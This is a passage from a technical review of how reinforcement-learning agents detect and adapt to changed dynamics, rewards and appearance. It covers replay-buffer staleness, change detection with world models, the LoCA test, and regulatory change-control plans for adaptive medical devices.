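Suppose an agent is estimating one number in the current dynamics, such as a car's deceleration. It has $n_{\text{old}}$ measurements from before the number changed by $M$, and $n_{\text{new}}$ fresh ones, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If it gives the old average a weight of $\beta$ and the fresh average a weight of $1-\beta$, the expected squared error is

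$$(\beta M)^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{\beta^2}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

The first term is the bias from stale data, and the second is the variance from having a limited number of measurements. The error is smallest when

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + n_{\text{new}}/n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}\,(M/\sigma)^2}$$

With 900 old measurements, 100 fresh ones and $\sigma = 1$, the best weight on the old data is 0.9 if nothing has changed. It falls to 0.47 for a change of 0.1 and to 0.01 for a change of 1.

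An agent that samples evenly from a replay buffer cannot set this weight freely. If a fraction $\rho$ of its $N$ measurements is stale, its error is $\rho^2M^2 + \sigma^2/N$. If it uses only the newest $w$ measurements, of which a fraction $\rho_w$ is stale, its error is $\rho_w^2M^2 + \sigma^2/w$. Provided that the window is less stale than the buffer, the two errors are equal when

$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w-1/N}{\rho^2-\rho_w^2}}$$

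Discarding old data reduces the error only if the change is larger than $M^*$. For $\sigma = 1$, a window of 100, a buffer of 1,000, and stale fractions of 0.9 in the buffer and 0.5 in the window,

$$M^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.01-0.001}{0.81-0.25}} \approx 0.13$$

For a braking car whose measurements have a typical error of 0.5 metres per second squared, the threshold would be about 0.06. Rain changes the deceleration by 4, which is far above the threshold. The threshold is low because 100 measurements are plenty to estimate a single number. A neural network that predicts how a whole robot moves needs far more data, so it loses more by discarding some.

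The threshold also rises with the share of stale data in the window. If 80 per cent of the window were stale, $M^*$ would be 0.23. If the window were at least as stale as the whole buffer, discarding would not help, however large the change. This can happen just after old conditions return, because all the newest data comes from the conditions that have just ended.

### A walking robot with weakened motors

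Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3. Every run continued from a partly trained agent, and in three of the four conditions the dynamics changed after another 40,000 frames. In the first, the actuators permanently lost half their gain, so each command had half its usual effect. In the second, one actuator stopped working. In the third, the gain switched between normal and half every 20,000 frames. The fourth condition was a control with no change.

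The simplest strategies were to train on the full buffer of up to a million transitions, or on only the newest 10,000. A third strategy used the full buffer but gave less weight to transitions that the current model predicted badly.

*Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) presents WMAR, which is designed to preserve a diverse set of experience. WMAR trains on two buffers of about 262,000 observations each. One holds the newest data, and the other holds a random sample of everything the agent has experienced, in chunks of 512 steps. Each chunk receives a random number on arrival, and the buffer keeps the chunks with the highest numbers, so a chunk's age does not affect whether it is kept. When agents learned four Atari games in succession, WMAR lost 0.07 of its normalised score on earlier games, compared with 0.67 for DreamerV3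 with the same amount of memory. However, WMAR was slower on average to learn each new game.

The table gives the walker's average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, across five runs. The age score is the probability that a randomly chosen stale transition is older than a randomly chosen fresh one. A score of 1 means age separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

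| Change | Age score | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | Weighted by prediction error | WMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of gain | 1.00 | 177 | 323 | 163 | 387 |
| One actuator fails | 1.00 | 232 | 404 | 246 | 418 |
| Gain falls and recovers repeatedly | 0.54 | 481 | 290 | 464 | 484 |
| No change | – | 936 | 735 | 936 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data almost doubled the return after a permanent loss of gain, but cut it by 40 per cent when the old conditions kept coming back. Much of that drop is due to the length of the window of recent data. The walker stores one transition every two frames, so the window covers 20,000 frames, exactly as long as each set of conditions lasts. At every switch, the window therefore contains no data from the conditions about to resume.

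WMAR did well under both patterns of change, although its lead over the next-best strategy was often small compared with the variation between runs. It looks like the safest choice for an operator who cannot predict the pattern. But it lost 13 per cent of the return when nothing changed, and many machines run in steady conditions most of the time.

Weighting transitions by prediction error did not help after the permanent changes. A model trained mostly on old data probably predicts that data well, so the outdated transitions keep their weight.

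### Size, frequency and timing

In a further set of runs, a buffer of 10,000 transitions drawn at random from the whole history scored 128 after the permanent loss of gain, compared with 220 for the full buffer and 288 for the newest 10,000 transitions. The benefit therefore came from having recent data, not from having less data. Emptying the buffer once, at the moment of the change, scored higher still, at 425. Under recurring change, however, it scored 312, compared with 487 for the full buffer.

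The size of the change mattered too. In runs from the same group of starting agents, keeping only recent data reduced the return by 154 points when the actuators lost 40 per cent of their gain, but raised it by 68 points when they lost 50 per cent. The short window reduced the return more when the gain switched back and forth more often, by up to 287 points. A window of 20,000 transitions made this loss smaller at every switching frequency. By contrast, the regret bounds would favour a shorter window when switching is frequent, because frequent switching increases the total variation.

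With DreamerV3 on a simulated cheetah, keeping only recent data raised the score by 184 points after an actuator failed but lowered it by 126 under recurring change. WMAR raised it by 111 and lowered it by 42 in the same two conditions. With TD-MPC2, keeping only recent data lowered the score by 123 points under recurring change and raised it by 8 after permanent damage, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. TD-MPC2 may have had little room to improve, because it still scored nearly 800 after the damage with its full buffer. The evidence that discarding old data hurts when conditions return is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps when a change is permanent.

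All of these agents were model-based. Model-free agents that train from a replay buffer, such as MR.Q, face the same choice, because stale transitions distort their value estimates. PPO avoids this choice because it discards each batch of experience after training on it.

### Detecting a change from the motors

Emptying the buffer at the right moment requires the agent to know when conditions changed. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris looked for the moment in the robot's own records, without using the simulator's settings. For each joint in each episode, they calculated the actuator response

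$$K = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,\Delta v_t}{\epsilon + \sum_t a_t^2}$$

where $a_t$ is the command at step $t$, $\Delta v_t$ is the change in the joint's speed over that step, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. $K$ is roughly the change in speed per unit of command, so it falls when a motor weakens. A change-point algorithm then divided the series of episodes into segments with different average responses. It added a boundary only if the better fit outweighed a fixed penalty.

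In all five runs, the algorithm located the permanent loss of gain one episode after it happened. A simple rule then discarded old data if the estimated loss of response was at least 40 per cent and the estimated age score was at least 0.87. The rule led to the better choice in only three of the five runs, because the estimated age score was too low in the other two. In one of those two, the estimated loss was also too low.

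The rule was right in 19 of 24 saved runs with permanent or recurring changes. Most of these runs were of types where the full buffer did better on average, so a rule that never discarded anything might have scored about as well. The algorithm also missed some later switches when changes recurred, and the measured response sometimes drifted when the dynamics had not changed, because that response depends on how the robot moves. The algorithm analysed each run after it had finished, which is easier than deciding during operation.

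### Surprise in a world model

An agent with a world model can also compare its predictions with what happens. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, did this with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. At each step, the model predicts the latent state $z$ from its history $h$, and then revises the prediction when it receives the camera image $x$. The size of the revision measures surprise. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

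$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $h_0$ is an empty history. The left side is the surprise. The right side is the limit, which measures how much the image alone improves on a guess made with neither image nor history. In familiar conditions, the model can predict the next state well from the history, so the surprise stays below the limit. The limit is computed from the model, so designers do not have to tune an alarm threshold for changes they cannot foresee.

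The new detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent in every environment in the main comparison. RIQN, an earlier detector from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), had rates of 17 to 43 per cent on four Atari games. The new detector detected almost at once when the cars in one game became invisible. Changes in physics were often harder to detect. It took between 6 and 60 steps on average to detect altered friction for two simulated robots, and its scores were hardly better than chance when a four-legged robot's joints became stiffer or looser.

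The detector could also wrongly flag an unfamiliar view as a change in the environment. An agent that had always gone through a door from left to right had rarely seen the back of the door, so it treated that view as a novelty. The detector was 49 per cent accurate in that test, and 91 per cent accurate when the agent had trained from both sides.

Zollicoffer and colleagues argue against waiting for rewards to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover. For the braking car, the first sharp drop in reward could come from the collision itself. A world model would also miss dormant drift, such as rain when the car brakes only gently.

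### Signals for a model-free agent

A model-free agent has no predicted next state to compare with reality, but it can measure the uncertainty in its value estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced UBOOD, a detector based on this uncertainty. It worked with uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of networks, but failed with a less computationally demanding method that randomly switches off parts of one network.

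*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) compared UBOOD, which relies on uncertainty in value estimates, with a detector that learns the dynamics. The tests used a model-free actor-critic agent in four simulated environments. When parameters such as gravity, mass and wind changed, UBOOD scored between 0.38 and 0.67 and the learned dynamics model scored between 0.70 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. UBOOD did much better, at 0.76 to 0.88, at recognising states that the agent had rarely visited. On a wet road, a value estimate would show little uncertainty, as would an ensemble of dynamics models, because the car's speed and distance resemble those in training.

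Designers can train value estimates to be more sensitive to changed conditions. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, train several critics to agree in the normal simulator and disagree in altered versions. They then run the critics on recorded data from the real environment and release the policy only if the critics agree. The method needs no dynamics model, but its sensitivity depends on which alterations designers include. It also checks for changes only before deployment, not during it.

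It may be simpler to give the model-free agent a small dynamics model that it uses only for detection. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors on frozen model-free policies in six environments. Their own detector, which compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state, ranked first. They recommend a version with only the forward model, which was about as accurate and raised the alarm two steps sooner. Even the two-model detector took less than two microseconds per step, so a small onboard computer could probably run it. Three of the four faults in the main comparison corrupted the sensor readings and the fourth jammed an actuator, so the ranking is weaker evidence about changes such as lower grip.

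A model-free agent can have much the same warning signal as a model-based one if designers add a predictor. Detecting changes is therefore a reason to include a dynamics model in the system, but not necessarily to plan with it.

These predictors miss changes that affect only the rewards, because the transitions still look normal. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a model-free test that covers this case. For each possible change point, the test estimates the optimal action values from the data before and after it, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would produce. The agent then trains only on data from after the latest detected change. In simulations, the test kept false alarms near the chosen rate but detected gradual changes less readily than abrupt ones. It works on batches of records from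 many people or machines, so it suits a health programme or a vehicle fleet better than a single car that has to react within a second.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Mittag and colleagues set most of their alarms to go off in about 5 per cent of time steps when nothing was wrong. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Averaging the scores over 20 steps made the detector more accurate, but lengthened the detection delay from 2 steps to 6 in tests with moderately severe faults. The average delay over faults of all severities was 11 steps, in which the car would travel 22 metres at 20 m/s. Prashant and colleagues' detector can guarantee a chosen detection rate, but they acknowledge that guaranteeing a high rate brings many false alarms.

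Published accuracy figures can also mislead. Eight of the 15 detectors falsely detected changes in runs that had none, because their scores tend to drift during an episode. Comparing each score with one from the same moment of an unchanged run removes this error. Liu (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, found that a model-free detector located some changes wrongly when it compared data over an unsuitable length of time.

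The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it makes a car slow down, the car loses a little time, while a missed alarm could lead to a crash. If it makes the agent delete its old data, the loss may be permanent. Designers can therefore use a sensitive alarm to trigger caution and require stronger evidence before the agent stops training on old data. If memory allows, the agent can also store that data in case the old conditions return.

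## Transfer to new goals and new conditions

An agent that has kept the right data must still use it to make better decisions. Many agents with neural-network models fail to do this quickly, even on toy problems, although supporters of model-based learning expect them to. The braking car did it by replacing one number in a formula and recomputing every stopping distance.

When only the goal changes, a model-based agent can reuse a correct dynamics model. When the dynamics change, the model is wrong until the agent corrects it, and it helps only if correcting it is faster than relearning a policy.

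To reuse a model, the agent also has to know the new goal. Engineers can give some planners a new speed limit directly, but DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn to predict rewards from experience. They have to learn a new goal by acting, then apply what they learned to places they have not revisited.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

Neuroscientists distinguish two decision-making systems in people and animals: a habitual system that repeats actions that led to reward, and a deliberative system that works out where each action would lead. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues studied both in people with a two-step task. The first step offers two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other one, and either stage may bring a reward. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a purely habitual learner repeats its first choice, while a learner with a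 model switches because the other option is more likely to lead back to the stage that gave the reward.

To apply this idea to machines, *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. The episode ends and the agent earns a reward only when it reaches one of them. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it cannot leave. Training has three phases.

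| Phase | Where training episodes start | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | only inside the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | anywhere | 1 | 2 |

Changing only the reward at T1 changes the best action almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.97, the agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach a reward twice as large. On a grid 25 squares long, it should therefore head for T1 from almost every square in Phase 1 and, after the reward changes, for T2 from almost every square outside the zone.

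During Phase 2, the agent observes only the area around T1. It can learn that the reward at T1 is now 1, but to act on this elsewhere it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the way to T2. An agent that learns only about the states it visits cannot do this. In Phase 3, the agent can visit the whole environment again and relearn by trial and error, so improvement in that phase does not show that it uses a model.

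The original test measured agents only in Phase 3. If $f_i$ is the share of test episodes that reach T2 at the $i$-th evaluation, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations, the LoCA regret is

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

A regret of zero means that the agent was already going to T2 when Phase 3 began. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified this evaluation in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measure average reward throughout, starting test episodes anywhere, and call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible reward in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. They use Phase 3 only to help explain a failure, for example by showing that the agent could not have learned the new task from any data.

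### Small grids and MuZero

The table gives results from van Seijen and colleagues for agents that store their estimates in lookup tables. Sarsa is a model-free relative of Q-learning. Regret is in thousands of training steps. The middle column is for agents that learned the changed task from scratch.

| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
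| Model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Same, learning its model ten times more slowly | 78.8 | 0 |
| Model that predicts 1 step ahead, limited planning | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts 2 steps ahead, limited planning | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Model that predicts 5 steps ahead, limited planning | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Sample efficiency on one task is a poor guide to how well a method adapts. The slow model learner took more than twice as long as Sarsa to learn from scratch but adapted perfectly. In the last three rows, predicting further ahead sped up learning from scratch but ruined adaptation.

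Wan and colleagues traced such failures to four causes, two of which occur even in small tabular problems. First, the agent may update its value function only for the state it is in, so during Phase 2 it corrects the values around T1 and leaves the others unchanged. Second, the model may depend on the old policy. For example, if a model predicts the state two steps ahead from the first action alone, its prediction depends on the second action the agent used to take. Outside the zone, it therefore continues to predict movement towards T1.

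They compared three model-based agents on a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three did about equally well in Phase 1, but only one adapted in Phase 2. It had a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. The other two, which had the faults just described, scored lower than model-free Sarsa. Sarsa had not adapted either, but it still went to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The agent that updated only its current state probably did this because its old values led it to the edge of the zone and its new ones turned it back. A partly corrected agent can therefore perform worse than one that has learned nothing about the change, which matters for a vehicle that might hesitate in traffic.

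MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model and uses it to search ahead. On Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, its LoCA regret ranged from 2.2 to 6.1 depending on two settings, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa. MuZero benefited from its model, but even its best result fell short of the zero regret that a good planner achieves on a grid. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to its value function, which learns only from states the agent has visited.

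### PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the replay buffer

The other two causes arise when a neural network learns the model from a replay buffer. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet, which plans at each step, and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets. The agents saw only camera images. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted in Phase 2.

When the agents kept all their data, old experience of the higher reward at T1 interfered with the new, and the models kept overestimating the reward there. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly. But because all its new data came from around T1, its reward predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training a network on one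 region changes the parameters it uses for the others.

Emptying the buffer worked well for the simulated walker that lost half its motor power, because that change affected every movement and the walker could gather fresh data on all of them. In the LoCA test, however, most of the old data is still correct, and the agent cannot replace it.

Wan and colleagues avoided the dilemma with a simpler model, a modified version of linear Dyna, which makes predictions as weighted sums of features. Each feature covers a small region, so learning about one place barely affects the others. When planning started from states the agent had visited, the modified algorithm came close to the best possible reward in Phase 2, even when moves were partly random. The same design with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried, and longer training in Phase 2 eventually erased the reward at T2 from the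 model.

### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed which transition the buffer deletes. An ordinary full buffer drops its oldest transition, wherever it came from. Theirs drops the oldest one near the new transition. To judge nearness, a network $f$ learns from early random exploration to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. Two states $s$ and $s'$ count as neighbours if

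$$\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert < D$$

and the buffer holds at most a fixed number of transitions per neighbourhood. Fresh data from around T1 then displaces stale data from around T1 and leaves the route to T2 alone.

With this buffer, a Dyna agent with neural networks adapted on both Mountain Car and a small grid that it observed as an image. On Mountain Car the buffer stored about 30,000 transitions. The best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million, and the agent using it failed to adapt. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with this buffer on the arm task. By the end of Phase 2, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5 instead of the true 1, so it still had reason to prefer T1 to T2, where the reward was 2. With a small ordinary buffer, it estimated the reward at T1 correctly but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it estimated the reward at T1 as about 1 and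 remained sufficiently accurate elsewhere.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes of reward, in tasks that were easy to explore. The arm reached its target in about 25 actions, and a longer task would be harder to plan. Local forgetting is also better suited to a change in one place, such as ice on a bridge, than to a widespread change such as rain. Rain makes all the dry-road data out of date at once, but the buffer would discard it only for the speeds and distances at which the car had since driven in the wet.

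### Partial models

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that divides its model, as well as its data, into one part for each group of states. The agent groups states by the rewards it finds there, and in the LoCA tasks it consistently settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When a reward does not fit any known pattern, the agent works out which group the reward belongs to, deletes that group's data and retrains only that part of the model.

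One version kept three complete models and used three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. The other kept one network with three separate reward predictors and used about as much as an ordinary agent. With a Dyna agent, both versions adapted faster than local forgetting. The single-network version also did so with PlaNet and Dreamer.

Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one variant, making the zone around T1 slippery in Phase 2, so that moves there slipped with probability 0.2. Partial models still did best. This is weak evidence about changed dynamics because, after detecting a change, the version that needs less computation freezes everything except one reward predictor, so it cannot learn that the ground has become slippery. It could still pass the test because the slipping happened only in a place the agent should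 now avoid.

### What is known about current agents

There seem to be no published LoCA results for TD-MPC2, and none that clearly identify DreamerV3 as the agent tested, so the failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 do not establish how these newer agents would perform. But both newer agents still train neural networks from large replay buffers, and Wan and colleagues argue that interference from old data is inevitable for any agent that does so in a changing environment. Designers have no good reason to assume that the newer agents avoid this problem.

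Some agents try to infer the current goal from recent experience instead of retraining. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) tested this with a version of Dreamer on a simulated running robot whose target speed kept changing. The paper reports that the method failed when the target changed every 200 steps, probably because the agent needed longer than that to infer the new target.

### World models that infer the conditions

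When the dynamics change, an agent can correct its model by retraining or by treating the conditions as an input. Rapid motor adaptation does the latter for a model-free policy. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, do it for DreamerV3. Their method, DALI, adds a network $g$ that compresses the last $K$ steps of observations $o$ and actions $a$ into a short description of the context:

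$$c_t = g(o_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1})$$

The network learns by helping to predict the next observation. For these predictions to be accurate, $c_t$ has to capture conditions, such as gravity, that change an action's effects. The world model receives $c_t$ along with each observation, so both the predictions and the policy can adapt to new conditions within a few dozen steps, without retraining.

Röder and colleagues trained agents to swing a ball on a string into a cup under varying gravity and string length, then tested them outside the training range. For example, gravity was between 0.5 and 1.5 times Earth's in training, and 0.1 or 2 times Earth's in testing. A second task used a two-legged walker with varying gravity and motor strength. Within the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The table gives their scores outside it, and DALI's row gives the better score from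 two training methods for each task.

| Agent | Ball and cup, sensor readings | Ball and cup, images | Walker, sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with domain randomisation | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Given the true conditions, at the encoder only | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Given the true conditions, throughout the model | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

On the ball and cup, DALI improved on domain randomisation by 88 per cent with sensor readings and 96 per cent with images, but it still lost more than half of the score it achieved in familiar conditions. On the walker, where the test conditions were less extreme, the gain was 4 per cent. Absolute scores matter more than relative gains for a safety-critical system, and DALI's scores on the ball and cup are too low to rely on.

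Agents that received the true gravity and string length did worse outside the training range than the agent that had to infer them. Röder and colleagues suggest that the agents given the true values overfitted to those seen in training. Giving a car's controller the exact grip of the road may not be enough if it has never trained on a road that slippery. When the input was images of the walker, however, an agent that received the true conditions did best, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for DALI.

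The inferred context is also hard to interpret. When the researchers altered the most influential of its eight numbers, the model predicted that the ball would swing as if gravity were stronger and the string shorter. An engineer could not tell from that number which of the two had changed. DALI's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the agent's actions reveal differences between conditions, but gentle braking would not reveal them.

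### Separating the vehicle from its surroundings

A heavier load changes how a car responds to its controls but not how other traffic behaves. DreamerV3 learns both in one model, so an error about the car can spread to its predictions about everything else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, split the two. With $s^i$ for the state of the car and $s^e$ for its surroundings, they assume that

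$$P(s'\mid s,a) = P(s^{e\prime}\mid s^e, s^i)\; P(s^{i\prime}\mid s^i, a)$$

A standard physical formula with adjustable parameters describes the car, and a neural network predicts the surroundings. The policy chooses the car's next position rather than a steering angle, and a conventional feedback controller computes the commands to reach it.

In simulated traffic with the car unchanged, the method succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes on a roundabout, compared with 53 per cent for DreamerV3. It did slightly worse than DreamerV3 at a T-junction (88 versus 91 per cent) and on scenarios from real traffic records (77 versus 79 per cent). A simple rule-based driver achieved 93 per cent on the traffic records, though it received exact positions instead of images.

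Li and colleagues then scaled the car's mass and maximum steering angle to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their training values. DreamerV3's performance fell sharply in most of the 25 combinations. The split model's performance was stable when the mass changed and improved with a larger maximum steering angle. In one example with both factors at 0.75, DreamerV3 left the road, but the split model reached its destination.

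Both failed when the steering angle was reduced. The researchers tried using the formula to correct DreamerV3's commands so that the altered car would move as the original would have. This helped when the mass changed, since a heavier car can often follow the same path if it pushes harder. It helped less when the wheels could no longer turn far enough, because no command would produce the old path. Similarly, no pedal pressure restores the braking car's dry-road deceleration in rain, so it has to plan to brake earlier.

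To adapt to a changed car, the policy needs to have encountered such changes in training. Li and colleagues trained the policy on predicted trajectories with restricted steering and gave it the ratio of new to old parameters as an input. At half the steering angle, this approach earned much more reward than the split model alone. In another test, the car started with wrong parameter estimates and refitted the formula after every ten episodes, while the policy stayed fixed. The estimates moved towards the true values, and the reward tended to rise. Engineers could approve such a policy once and allow only a few physical quantities to be updated afterwards.

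These results do not show that a model-free policy would have performed worse with the altered cars, because the researchers did not test the two model-free agents, SAC and PPO, under those conditions. Before any change, SAC succeeded in 30 per cent of roundabout episodes and PPO in 1 per cent. Even the split model collided in 26 per cent of its roundabout episodes with the car unaltered.

If the agent's inputs can't represent a change, the agent has to keep training. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) did this with a real scale-model car. Adapting to a single change in the car's dynamics took about 10,000 steps, and moving from the simulator to the real car took about 40,000. At ten decisions a second, that would be about 17 minutes and a little over an hour, respectively.

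### When only the appearance changes

New lighting or a new background can disable a camera-based agent even when the goal and dynamics stay the same. *VIGOR* argues that planners are especially vulnerable. An unfamiliar image gives the planner the wrong starting latent state, and the model carries that error through every predicted step, whereas a model-free policy uses the image for one decision at a time.

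The paper's agents were trained on clean images and tested under seven kinds of visual change. The table gives average returns on the DeepMind Control Suite and on Robosuite, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. SRM is a model-free agent that trains on images with parts of their frequency spectrum removed.

| Agent | Type | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | model-based | 599 | 40 |
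| DreamerV3 | model-based | 635 | 64 |
| SRM | model-free | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | model-based | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | model-based | 778 | 132 |

Plain TD-MPC2 had the lowest average of all the agents tested, and the strongest existing agent was model-free. VIGOR keeps TD-MPC2's planner but changes the model's training. It heavily distorts half of the images in each batch and requires the model to predict the same future latent states from them as from the ordinary images. Removing this requirement cut the score on two of the Robosuite tasks by more than half. The same training also raised DreamerV3's score above SRM's, so the robustness here came mostly from training the model to ignore image distortions. VIGOR still had difficulty with rotated cameras, and it does not address changes in the dynamics.

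### Fast dynamics that the designers left out

Conditions can also differ from the designers' assumptions from the first day. A motor does not deliver its full torque the instant it receives a command, and engineers often leave out such short delays. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this does to each kind of learner, using a simple description of a servo motor:

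$$G(s) = \frac{1}{s\,(1+s)\,(1+\tau s)}$$

The extra time constant $\tau$ measures how slowly the motor responds to a command. Both learners observed the motor's angle and speed but not the state associated with the delay. The model-based learner fitted a linear model without the delay and computed the best controller for that model. The model-free learner estimated action values directly from data.

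For each value of $\tau$, the researchers made the controller more cautious until it met the same two stability requirements. They then measured how long the motor took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the way to a new position.

| Neglected time constant | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
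| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

With no neglected delay, the two controllers were equally fast. A neglected delay one hundredth as long as the motor's main time constant made the model-free controller almost ten times slower than the model-based one, and a delay one tenth as long made it almost 50 times slower. Smoothing the measurements and commands reduced the problem considerably, but the model-free method remained less robust.

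This is one linear example with a classical model-free method, not a deep policy trained in a simulator. The racing drone Swift flew well with a model-free policy, but its designers had simulated its flight controller and corrected the simulator with real data. A policy that receives its recent actions as input, as in rapid motor adaptation, can probably also infer part of a delay that its current sensor readings do not reveal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a learner without a model is immune to modelling errors. Someone has to choose what the state includes, and leaving out a fast component can harm the model-free learner more than the model-based one.

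### How a correction reaches the policy

How quickly an agent adapts depends on what its model or policy takes as input and on what has to happen before new information affects its actions. As a result, these experiments do not divide neatly into model-based successes and model-free failures.

| System | What carries news of the change | What has to happen before actions change |
|---|---|---|
| Braking car with a formula | one measured deceleration | recompute the stopping distance |
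| Rapid motor adaptation (model-free) | the last half-second of movement | nothing, since the estimate is an input to the policy |
| DALI (model-based) | a short window of recent steps | nothing, for the same reason |
| TD-MPC2 (model-based) | new data in the buffer | retrain the model, and the value function for anything beyond the plan |
| DreamerV3 (model-based) | new data in the buffer | retrain the model, then the actor and critic |
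| Q-learning (model-free) | new rewards and transitions | revisit the affected states |

Rapid motor adaptation and DALI respond at once because their designers prepared them for a range of conditions, and DALI's scores show how much performance can drop outside that range. DreamerV3 can in principle learn about any change, but its policy stays the same until further training updates it. Retraining may also involve too much data to be limited to what changed. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) suggests one way to narrow it. When the researchers altered part of a simulation after training, DreamerV3's predictions for some unaffected parts of a robot arm stayed about as accurate as before, so the pattern of errors may indicate which part of a model needs correcting.

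Designers can check this path before deployment with a version of the LoCA test. They could make one bridge icy in the simulator, let the agent train only on that bridge, and then start it on the far side of town. An agent that uses its model well would take another route when the detour is worthwhile, and would still brake normally on dry roads it had not driven since the change.

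## What regulators and operators allow

Even if an agent passes such a test, regulators might not let it keep adapting once it is in use. No binding rule described here mentions model-based or model-free learning, but the rules still influence the choice between them because they determine whether a system may learn after release, how long an update takes to approve, what evidence designers must supply, whether an agent may experiment on people or machinery, and who is liable for the results.

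### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Its original application can instead include a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assess their impact.

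The FDA issued this guidance in December 2024 and again on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance is final but contains only nonbinding recommendations. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary, suggests that such plans may be especially useful for devices designed to change over time.

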